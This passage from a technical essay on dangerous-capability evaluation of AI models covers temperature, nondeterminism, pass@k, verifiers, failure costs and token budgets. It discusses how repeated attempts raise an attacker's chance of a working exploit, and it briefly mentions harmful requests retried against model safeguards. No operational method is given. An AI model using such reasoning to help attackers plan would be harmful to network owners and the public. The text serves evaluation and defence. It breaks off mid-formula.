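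A higher temperature can also help a model finish. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. Its accuracy rose from 60.6% at temperature 0 to 65.0% at 0.6. It got stuck in repetitive loops in 29% of runs at temperature 0 and 18% at 0.6, and it reached its token limit about twice as often at temperature 0. The higher temperature did not help a smaller model that the compression had degraded more.

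Testers cannot always choose the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. A tester who reports "temperature 0" for such a model may be reporting a setting that had no effect.

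### Different answers at temperature 0

Even where the temperature setting works, a value of 0 does not guarantee that a hosted model will give the same output each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini, now an old model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time.

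The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Different batch sizes can lead the software to add numbers in a different order, which alters the last digits of the token scores. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, this can swap them, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable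 order and so add the numbers in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, since the calculations inside a language model normally give identical results when the whole workload is identical, including other people's requests.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in reasoning models, an early swap can change all the reasoning that follows. Messing cites a finding from the same line of work that the computing setup can shift accuracy by up to nine percentage points at temperature 0. Engineers can remove this variation with software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. A tester who runs an open model on such software can get identical answers on every run, but a tester who sends requests to a company's server usually has no control over this.

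The success rate at temperature 0 therefore depends on where the model runs. On fully reproducible software, it is 0 or 1 for every item, as in Guttman's model, so a judge's estimate of 0.3 could only be a population frequency or an expression of doubt. On a busy server, the rate could be 0.3, but it would be an average over the server's traffic, and hardly anyone would choose that traffic as the reference class for a dangerous capability.

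### A token's probability and an answer's probability

For some multiple-choice tests, a tester can read a language model's chance of success from the probabilities it computes, without running it repeatedly. The tester makes the model answer immediately with a single letter and takes the probability of the correct letter, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. This equals the model's success rate at temperature 1 if sampling is limited to those letters. It doesn't at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable letter. A correct letter with a probability of 0.40 is then chosen every time if the other three have 0.20 each, and never if one of them has 0.45.

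A model that reasons first has no single probability of this kind, because the probability of the final letter depends on the working that comes before it. Its chance of a correct answer is an average over all the workings it might write:

P(correct) = Σ P(working) × P(correct, given that working)

Suppose a model finds a sound line of reasoning in 70% of attempts and then gives the correct letter with probability 0.98. In the other 30% it makes an early mistake and gives the correct letter with probability 0.02. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69. A tester who checks the probability of the correct letter at the final token of one run will see 0.98 or 0.02, and could conclude that the model is almost certain to get the item right or almost certain to get it wrong. To estimate the 0.69, the tester has to run the model many times to sample different lines of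 reasoning.

Takayama and Shimizu's method combines token probabilities with right-or-wrong results. They assume that the token probabilities match the rate of right answers only when the prompts, sampling and answer extraction are comparable. When they combined MMLU data from two public leaderboards, one recording probabilities and the other right or wrong answers, the models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between the leaderboards.

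An open-ended item may have no single correct token whose probability can be looked up. An exploit, for example, can take many forms and counts as correct if it works.

### How many attempts

Once the tester has chosen the conditions, the number of attempts limits how precisely anyone can know the rate. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 0.07 to 0.65, at 95% confidence. The case of no successes matters most for dangerous capabilities, because it is tempting to read it as proof that the model can't do the task. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that n failures leave reasonably open, as a one-sided 95% bound:

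upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, with no success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Beyond the first few rows, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation. If a panel said that a borderline model would succeed on item C 30% of the time, ten straight failures would be fairly strong evidence that the tested model's rate is lower, because a model at 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Ten straight failures would be weak evidence against a rate of 20%, because a model at that rate would produce them about 11% of the time.

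The right number of attempts depends on what the tester wants to learn. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran each AI model 40 times on each item because they were fitting Rasch's model. With a single attempt, they could not have told whether a surprising failure was bad luck or a sign that Rasch's model did not fit.

### Few attempts or few items

More attempts on the same items can't remove the error that comes from having few items. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of questions the test represents). The two need different confidence intervals.

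The variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) shows why. In Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the formula for N items with R attempts each is:

variance = (B + W/R) / N

B measures how much the success rates differ between items. W, the average of p(1 − p) over the items, measures how much results vary between attempts on the same item. If the tester cares only about these items, the variance is just W/(NR).

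If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the items and 10% of the time on the other half, then B, the variance in success probability between items, is 0.16, and W, the average variance between attempts at the same item, is 0.09.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error for these items | Standard error for similar items in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 attempt each | 20 | 0.067 | 0.112 |
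| 20 items, 10 attempts each | 200 | 0.021 | 0.092 |
| 40 items, 1 attempt each | 40 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Testing forty items once each gives a better estimate of general performance than testing twenty items ten times each, with a fifth of the runs. But the 200 runs are much better for estimating performance on those twenty items. Treating the 200 runs as independent observations gives a standard error of 0.035, which is too large for performance on those twenty items and far too small for general performance.

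Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Repeating the runs endlessly would have narrowed the confidence interval for general performance by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. They couldn't statistically separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of the models. Repetition would probably matter more at temperatures above the 0.3 they used, or on a test with more items of medium difficulty.

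An Angoff cut score applies to the items that the panel rated. Benchmark accuracy shows whether a model's expected score on those items exceeds the cut, and if the estimate is imprecise, more attempts on each item will improve it. The broader conclusion that the model can break into well-defended networks in general depends on generalized accuracy, and only more items, or more varied ones, will reduce the uncertainty about that.

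Current official guidance covers both kinds of error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items using a power analysis (a calculation of how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size), and report the uncertainty. It also asks them to record the sampling settings, model version and hosting company, so that readers know what conditions a rate was measured under.

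A fixed number of attempts per item can waste runs on items whose rates are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that keeps sampling until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Pilditch (2026) reports in *Knowing When to Stop* that, in a test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the program saved between 57% and 97% of the runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success on such an item may be what the test was meant to find.

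## Several attempts: pass@k, repeated success and the need for a verifier

A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at an item will probably fail if someone runs it once, but more likely than not it will succeed at least once in 14 attempts. So a judge who writes 0.05 for a borderline model may be describing a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on how many attempts a user can make and whether the user would recognise a successful one.

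### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. All-k success is the chance that every attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and p is the single-attempt success rate:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-k success = pᵏ

When p is 0.05, pass@k reaches one half at k = 13.5, which rounds up to the 14 attempts given above. When p is 0.01, it takes 69 attempts. The table shows both measures for ten attempts.

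| Single-attempt success rate | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | under 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | over 0.999 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.90 |

Pass@k measures whether a model can do a task at all, given enough tries, while all-k success measures whether anyone could rely on it to do the task. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, proposed all-k success because a shop wants its refunds handled correctly every time. Someone breaking into a network needs only one working exploit, so pass@k is the natural measure of that threat. All-k success matters more if the model has to work unattended for weeks, or if the first failure would expose the attacker.

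The usual symbol for success on all k attempts is pass^k, which people mix up with pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts, but it labels the second figure "pass@8". That label must be wrong, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts can't be lower than the chance of success in one.

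The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), three models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks.

| Model | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with eight successes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 68% | 24% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Grok | 80% | 4% |

Opus ranks last in the first column, but only three tasks separate the models there, so the order could easily change on another set of tasks. Opus ranks first in the second column, with six tasks to Grok's one and Gemini's none, and that gap is harder to attribute to luck.

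The gap between the two measures also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in several categories. In one category, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so on each task it either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three, like the all-or-nothing group of models described earlier. In another category, 11 of the 13 agents did not succeed in all three attempts at any task.

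### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

A tester who has run a model n times on an item and counted c successes could take c/n as p and put it into the formula. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that made pass@k standard, the researchers show that this gives a biased answer. They look instead at every possible set of k runs from the n and work out what share of the sets contains at least one success:

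estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a tester has made 20 runs with 2 successes and wants to estimate pass@10. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the runs, and 43,758 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 0.763. Putting p = 0.1 into the simple formula gives 0.651.

If p really is 0.1, the right answer is 0.651, but the tester doesn't know p, and the count varies from one set of 20 runs to the next. If many testers each make 20 runs, their simple estimates will average about 0.57, because an unlucky count lowers the estimate more than a lucky one raises it. Their estimates from the other formula will average 0.651. The matching estimate of all-k success is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

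The estimator only works up to k = n, and it is most misleading when there are no successes. It then gives a pass@k of 0, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the true probability is zero. By the 95% bounds given earlier for runs of failures, p could still be as high as 3.0% after 100 straight failures, and a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. More generally, n straight failures never rule out, at 95% confidence, a 95% chance of at least one success in the next n attempts. A tester therefore needs many more than 100 runs to show that an attacker with 100 attempts would probably fail.

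Pass@k also does not set a limit on what the model could do after further training, as the same paper notes. "Can it ever be done?" therefore means "Can this model ever do it with its present weights and these settings?"

### Why the average success rate is not enough

For a whole test, pass@k is the average of the items' pass@k values. The average of p is not enough to calculate it. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, on which their model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

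| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three items | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Three items at the average rate of 0.36 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

The average rate overstates pass@k because it hides the hard item, which accounts for almost all the remaining failures. It understates the chance that all k attempts succeed. For ten attempts, the first item alone raises the average of that chance across the three items to 0.12, while three items at 0.36 each would have a chance of practically zero.

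The error is just as large in real data. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on 500 real software bugs. One of their agents fixed 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every bug had a success rate of 34.4%, the last two figures would be 87.9% and 0.5%. An Angoff panel rates items one at a time, so it can avoid this error by applying the formula to each item before adding up the results, but only if the ratings are propensities.

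### Power laws and the hardest items

In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured pass@k for up to 100 attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per item on mathematics and coding tests. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. The small Pythia models solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

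Brown and colleagues also found that the improvement often followed a power law. This is surprising because, on any single item, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.05, it halves about every 14 attempts. Under a power law, the total number of attempts has to grow by a fixed factor for each halving, so each halving takes more attempts than the last.

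Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the mix of items. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the items whose success rates are well above 1/k, and has almost certainly not solved those with rates well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of items with rates below 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of items with success rate p is A·p^(α−1), where A and α are constants and a smaller α means relatively more very hard items. The share below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−α), which is a power law. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, get the exact constant for large k from an integral:

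average failure rate = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ A p^(α−1) dp ≈ A Γ(α) k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, whose value is constant for a given α. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so α is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k can arise only if the success rates have this kind of tail near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had tried repeatedly to get past models' safeguards. On each item, failure fell exponentially with k. Average failure fell faster than any power law for one model. Its safeguards were the only ones that failed on every request within the allowed attempts, so it had no tail of very hard items.

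In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted curves of this kind to Brown and colleagues' results and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. At that value, halving the failures that further attempts can remove takes about seven times as many attempts. A power law like this describes a large pool of items. On a test of 20 items, the failure rate falls exponentially again once k is so large that only the hardest item is still in doubt.

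An exponent measured on an existing model may not hold for a borderline model that doesn't exist yet. In the simplified mathematical model of training in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026), more training data leaves fewer hard items, and the exponent rises until it reaches a limit set by the items themselves. If so, retries would help the better model more than the older model's curve suggests. Levi's evidence comes from simulations and two small experiments, so it is a reason for caution when extrapolating but doesn't provide a usable correction.

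An attacker with many possible targets can skip the hard ones. Meir and colleagues compare retrying one problem until it is solved with cycling through the unsolved problems, making one attempt at each. They prove that cycling solves more problems for the same number of attempts, because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. With an exponent below 1, retrying every problem until it is solved takes an infinite number of attempts per problem on average. A judge who imagines an attacker trying to breach one hardened server may therefore underestimate an attacker who would accept any server.

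### Why many attempts favour a higher temperature

At temperature 0 on fully reproducible software, retries add nothing. A slightly higher temperature usually makes success on easy items less reliable but makes some hard items solvable. Suppose it lowers the success rate on an easy item from 0.95 to 0.70 and raises the rate on a hard one from 0 to 0.02. With one attempt at each item, the lower temperature solves more on average. With 100 attempts at each, the easy item is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, and the higher temperature raises the chance of solving the hard one from 0 to 0.87. For one early code-writing model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100.

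Orly and colleagues prove that, with k attempts, an extra attempt adds most on items with success rates near 1/k. It adds much less on items with success rates more than about three times higher or six times lower than that. The best temperature for 100 attempts is therefore roughly the one that works best for items with a success rate around 1%.

A higher temperature isn't always better, though. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave four small models 1,024 attempts per question at each of twelve temperatures above 0. Different temperatures solved different hard questions, and they found no consistent link between a higher temperature and better reasoning. Pooling all the temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature of 0.6. Some of the differences on individual questions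 could easily be chance. On one competition problem, for example, a model succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Orly and colleagues found that a mixture of temperatures has only a modest advantage over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts. A tester who measures p at the best temperature for one attempt and then extrapolates to 100 attempts will probably underestimate the success rate a user could reach with that many attempts.

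### Recognising the attempt that worked

A tester computes pass@k from attempts that a grader has already marked, but a user has k unmarked answers and must find a good one among them. A user who can't do this reliably can lose most of the benefit of the extra attempts. Chen and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the problem's own tests to pick one, and 44.5% when they picked the attempt with the highest average token probability.

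Brown and colleagues found that the gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it widened with more attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. They also tried to pick out the correct answer without a key, using either a second model that scored the answers or a majority vote, which can't find an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

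Dangerous tasks differ a great deal in how easily success can be checked. An attacker can tell that an exploit works because they can now read a file that was out of reach. The check takes seconds and needs little skill, so the relevant figure is close to pass@k for a large k. A model's laboratory protocol may look equally convincing whether it is sound or not, and a flaw in an early step may show only when the product fails weeks later. A novice with ten protocols, one of them sound, has no quick way to tell which. If the novice can only pick one at random, the chance of success is p, however many protocols the model writes.

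Trying the protocols one after another would restore some of the benefit, but only as fast as the laboratory work allows. If each trial takes six weeks, a novice can complete eight in a year. With a success rate of 0.1 per protocol, the chance of at least one success in the year is 0.57, whereas pass@100 would be almost 1. The 0.57 figure also assumes that the novice carries out every step properly. A failed trial doesn't show whether the protocol or the novice was at fault, so the novice may discard a sound protocol. An expert who can spot the flaw on paper has a far better verifier, so the same model may give an expert a chance of success close to pass@k and a novice one nearer to p.

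### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most verifiers fall between a working exploit and a guess. Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the user stops at the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct with probability:

P(correct, given accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts make it likelier that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. If a model has a success rate of 0.01 and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, pass@100 is 0.63, but after 100 attempts the user has a correct answer only 17% of the time. Further attempts won't raise that figure. With a success rate of 0.1, the limit would be 69%.

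*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on two sets of programming problems. Each problem's ordinary tests accepted or rejected each answer, and a much larger set of hidden tests then checked the accepted answers. Weaker models produced more wrong answers that passed the ordinary tests. For some of them, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems whose ordinary tests were poor.

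They also gave each correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer that passed the verifier. Even with free computation, the best limit on attempts was often under ten, and it was zero for some weak models when the penalty exceeded the value of a correct answer. The limit is low because the verifier accepts answers to the easy items early, and mostly correctly. The items still open after several attempts are the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. An exploit that works on the attacker's test machine but crashes the real server is an example of a wrong answer with a large penalty.

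*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about late successes and supports it with checks by human experts. The more attempts a model needed before one passed, the more often the pass was false. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

A tester looking for dangerous capabilities can't discard a success just because it came after many attempts, so someone has to read it. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312, their model seemed to solve additional problems, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and found that the model had only guessed the final numbers.

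Running the same verifier several times and taking a majority vote may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an invented example in which the model is right 40% of the time and 60% of its wrong answers pass the verifier's check three times out of four. With one check per answer, an accepted answer has a 56% chance of being correct. Taking a majority over very many checks lowers this to 50%, because those wrong answers are now always accepted. A different kind of check would be more useful than another run of the same one.

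Verifiers also reject correct answers. This usually does less harm with retries, because the user can wait for another correct answer, but it can make an item look impossible. Of the 122 programming problems that Brown and colleagues could check, 35 had tests that failed solutions listed as correct. On one school mathematics problem with a wrong answer key, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts.

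### What a failed attempt costs

The formula for pass@k doesn't account for the consequences of failure. These are small for an attacker who can copy the target's software and rehearse on a private machine, since a failed attempt uses only computing time. But failed attempts against the live system can prevent further ones. A login page may lock the account after five wrong passwords, which limits k to 5 whatever the attacker's budget. An intrusion attempt may set off an alarm, after which the defenders fix the vulnerability.

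Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the whole campaign, and the attacker otherwise keeps going. The chance of ever succeeding is:

P(success before being stopped) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a single-attempt success rate of 0.05, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
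| 1 | 0.05 |

Two judges could agree on p and still disagree widely about the danger if one pictures a well-monitored network and the other a neglected one. The rows also show that defenders can cut the attacker's chance of success by more than half without changing the model, by raising the chance of detecting each failure from 1% to 10%.

In a laboratory, a failed attempt uses up materials and time, and some materials are hard to buy twice without attracting attention. Failures cost money even when nobody notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The total must include failed attempts, recovery and the work of reviewing results. At a success rate of 0.05, if each attempt costs $40 to run and check, each success costs $800 on average. That would deter a teenager acting out of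 boredom more than a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

### When attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, the estimators are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A tester can arrange that by resetting the simulated network. An attacker can't reset a real network, and a company that notices the third attempt may have patched its server before the fourth. An attacker who uses the error message from one attempt to improve the next may also do much better than the formulas predict.

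Attempts can also share a cause of failure without affecting one another. With the two versions of the instructions for item C described earlier, the model succeeded half the time on one and a tenth of the time on the other. A user who picks a version at random for each attempt has a success rate of 0.3 per attempt and a pass@10 of 0.97. A user who picks one version at random and keeps it has a pass@10 of either 0.999 or 0.65, which averages 0.83. Ten successes in ten attempts would be very rare for both users, but about 80 times more likely for the second. For a given average success rate, a shared condition that varies from user to user lowers the chance of at least one success and raises the chance that every attempt succeeds. A tester who varies the prompt between runs and applies the formula to the pooled rate will therefore overstate the average pass@k for users who each keep one prompt.

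Levi's 2024 paper quantifies dependence between attempts by counting each later attempt as a fraction of an independent one. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ), where a larger κ means stronger dependence. If κ is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth about 19 independent ones, and for a model with a success rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one success drops from 0.99 to 0.61. Levi found that this account fitted the curves of Brown and colleagues at large k about as well as one based on a mix of easy and hard items. A tester who has only a benchmark's average pass@k therefore can't tell whether progress slowed because some items are very hard or because the attempts repeated the same mistakes. Results for each item, in the order of the runs, would help to separate the two causes.

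## Success as a function of the token budget

The formulas for repeated attempts take the success rate of a single attempt as given, but an agent's success rate depends on how many tokens each attempt may use. Suppose a tester runs a model on item C ten times and caps each run at 50 million tokens. Four runs succeed, after 0.8, 3, 12 and 40 million tokens, so the success rate is 0.4. It would have been 0.1 with a cap of 1 million tokens, 0.2 with 5 million and 0.3 with 20 million. A judge's estimate of 0.3 would be right for only one of these four caps, 20 million tokens.

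The single number p therefore has to become a curve, p(B), the probability that the model has succeeded by the time it has used B tokens. OpenAI has measured something close to this for one famous item. In May 2026, one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then gave its models varying amounts of computation and recorded how often they solved the problem.

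### Why one score is a lower bound

A run that succeeds within 5 million tokens also counts as a success under any larger cap, so p(B) never falls as the budget B grows. Apart from sampling error, a score at one budget is therefore a lower bound on the score at every larger budget. If the curve was flat for a long stretch before the cap, this bound is probably close to the best score possible with the other settings unchanged. If the curve was still rising at the cap, the tester has learned only that the model can do at least this well.

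A tester can get the whole curve from one set of long runs, as in the example, or make separate runs at each cap. METR (2026) notes that the two methods agree only if an agent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far, not on what it expects. Someone with a week to do a job works differently from someone with a day, and an agent that knows its budget may too. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

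In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs at building a simulation, usually because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the cap, it passed 32 of 62. When the researchers doubled the cap but left the old figure in the instructions, it passed 4 of 4. The agent's success seems to have depended on the real limit rather than the stated one, though four runs are thin evidence.

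### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest set of curves. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. The researchers, who are based at AISI, measured it by counting all the tokens the model read and wrote. An agent rereads its context at every step, so this total can be many times larger than its output, and a budget in total tokens is not comparable with one in output tokens.

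The main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran ten times on every task in five benchmarks and could submit answers repeatedly in each run. In five runs, the model saw only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it saw whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. On the medical benchmark, where answers earn partial credit, the model saw its score.

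Long runs exceed a model's context window, so the model replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary once the run passed 130,000 tokens. A run could include up to 999 submissions, but it stopped early if another language model judged that at least the last three answers meant the same thing.

The five benchmarks were FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (questions by experts in many academic fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against doctors' checklists). For each benchmark, the table compares the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, with the expanded one. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

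| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Expanded budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
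| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The ± on the two largest gains is almost as large as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain. With twelve tasks, each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks, and the newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems.

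The raw gains also understate how sensitive TerminalBench is to budget. Its usual budget was already close to the expanded one, and per tenfold increase in budget its score rose nearly as much as FrontierMath's. The exception is HealthBench, whose score hardly changed when its budget grew more than 600-fold.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve level if its gain over the last doubling of tokens before the cap is equivalent to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. That threshold is about 0.3 percentage points per doubling, so a rise from 40% to 40.2% counts as level and a rise from 40% to 41% does not. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all six had levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. Each FrontierMath curve is based on only 60 runs, so one late success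 is enough to make it count as rising.

The team added older AISI data on two sets of hacking tasks, in which the models always learned whether they had succeeded. One set has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent must break into a program or system to find a hidden string. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, a single 32-step simulated attack on a company network, where three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off because it could get no further into the network, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

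Newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models had never solved and succeeded more consistently on the rest. Using fewer tokens per task contributed less. HealthBench was again the main exception. These gains by newer models are a problem for a panel that relies on earlier models' results, because an older model's curve may level off at a budget where a borderline model's would still be rising. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this and related work.

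Two models' curves can also cross. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave fifteen agents an hour for each scientific programming task and recorded when they succeeded. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes. Rasch's model gives each examinee a single ability, so it can't reproduce both rankings. A panel that placed its borderline model "slightly below Astra" would also have to specify the number of minutes.

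### Submitting again

Allowing several submissions within a run raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows how far the average scores in McFadyen and colleagues' study rose from the first submission to the highest level reached.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with feedback, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
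| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model told that its answer is wrong can try another, and it took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain, compared with three on FrontierMath. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with feedback could have tried each option until it found the right one.

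The gains without feedback were measured with scoring that credits a run if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. If only the last submission counts, p(B) may fall as B rises, so a score at a small budget is no longer a lower bound on the score at a larger one.

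An attacker would have this feedback only on tasks with a reliable verifier, such as writing an exploit, so the 25.2-point gain is a poor guide to what someone could get by asking a model obscure microbiology questions.

The rule about repeated answers also affected the curves. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and fewer than 8% reached the cap. Extra tokens can't help a run that has already been stopped. Some of the curves may therefore be flat because of how the test was run, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge, and a different scaffold might have kept the models searching.

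### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. The chance of success is:

one run with the whole budget: p(B)

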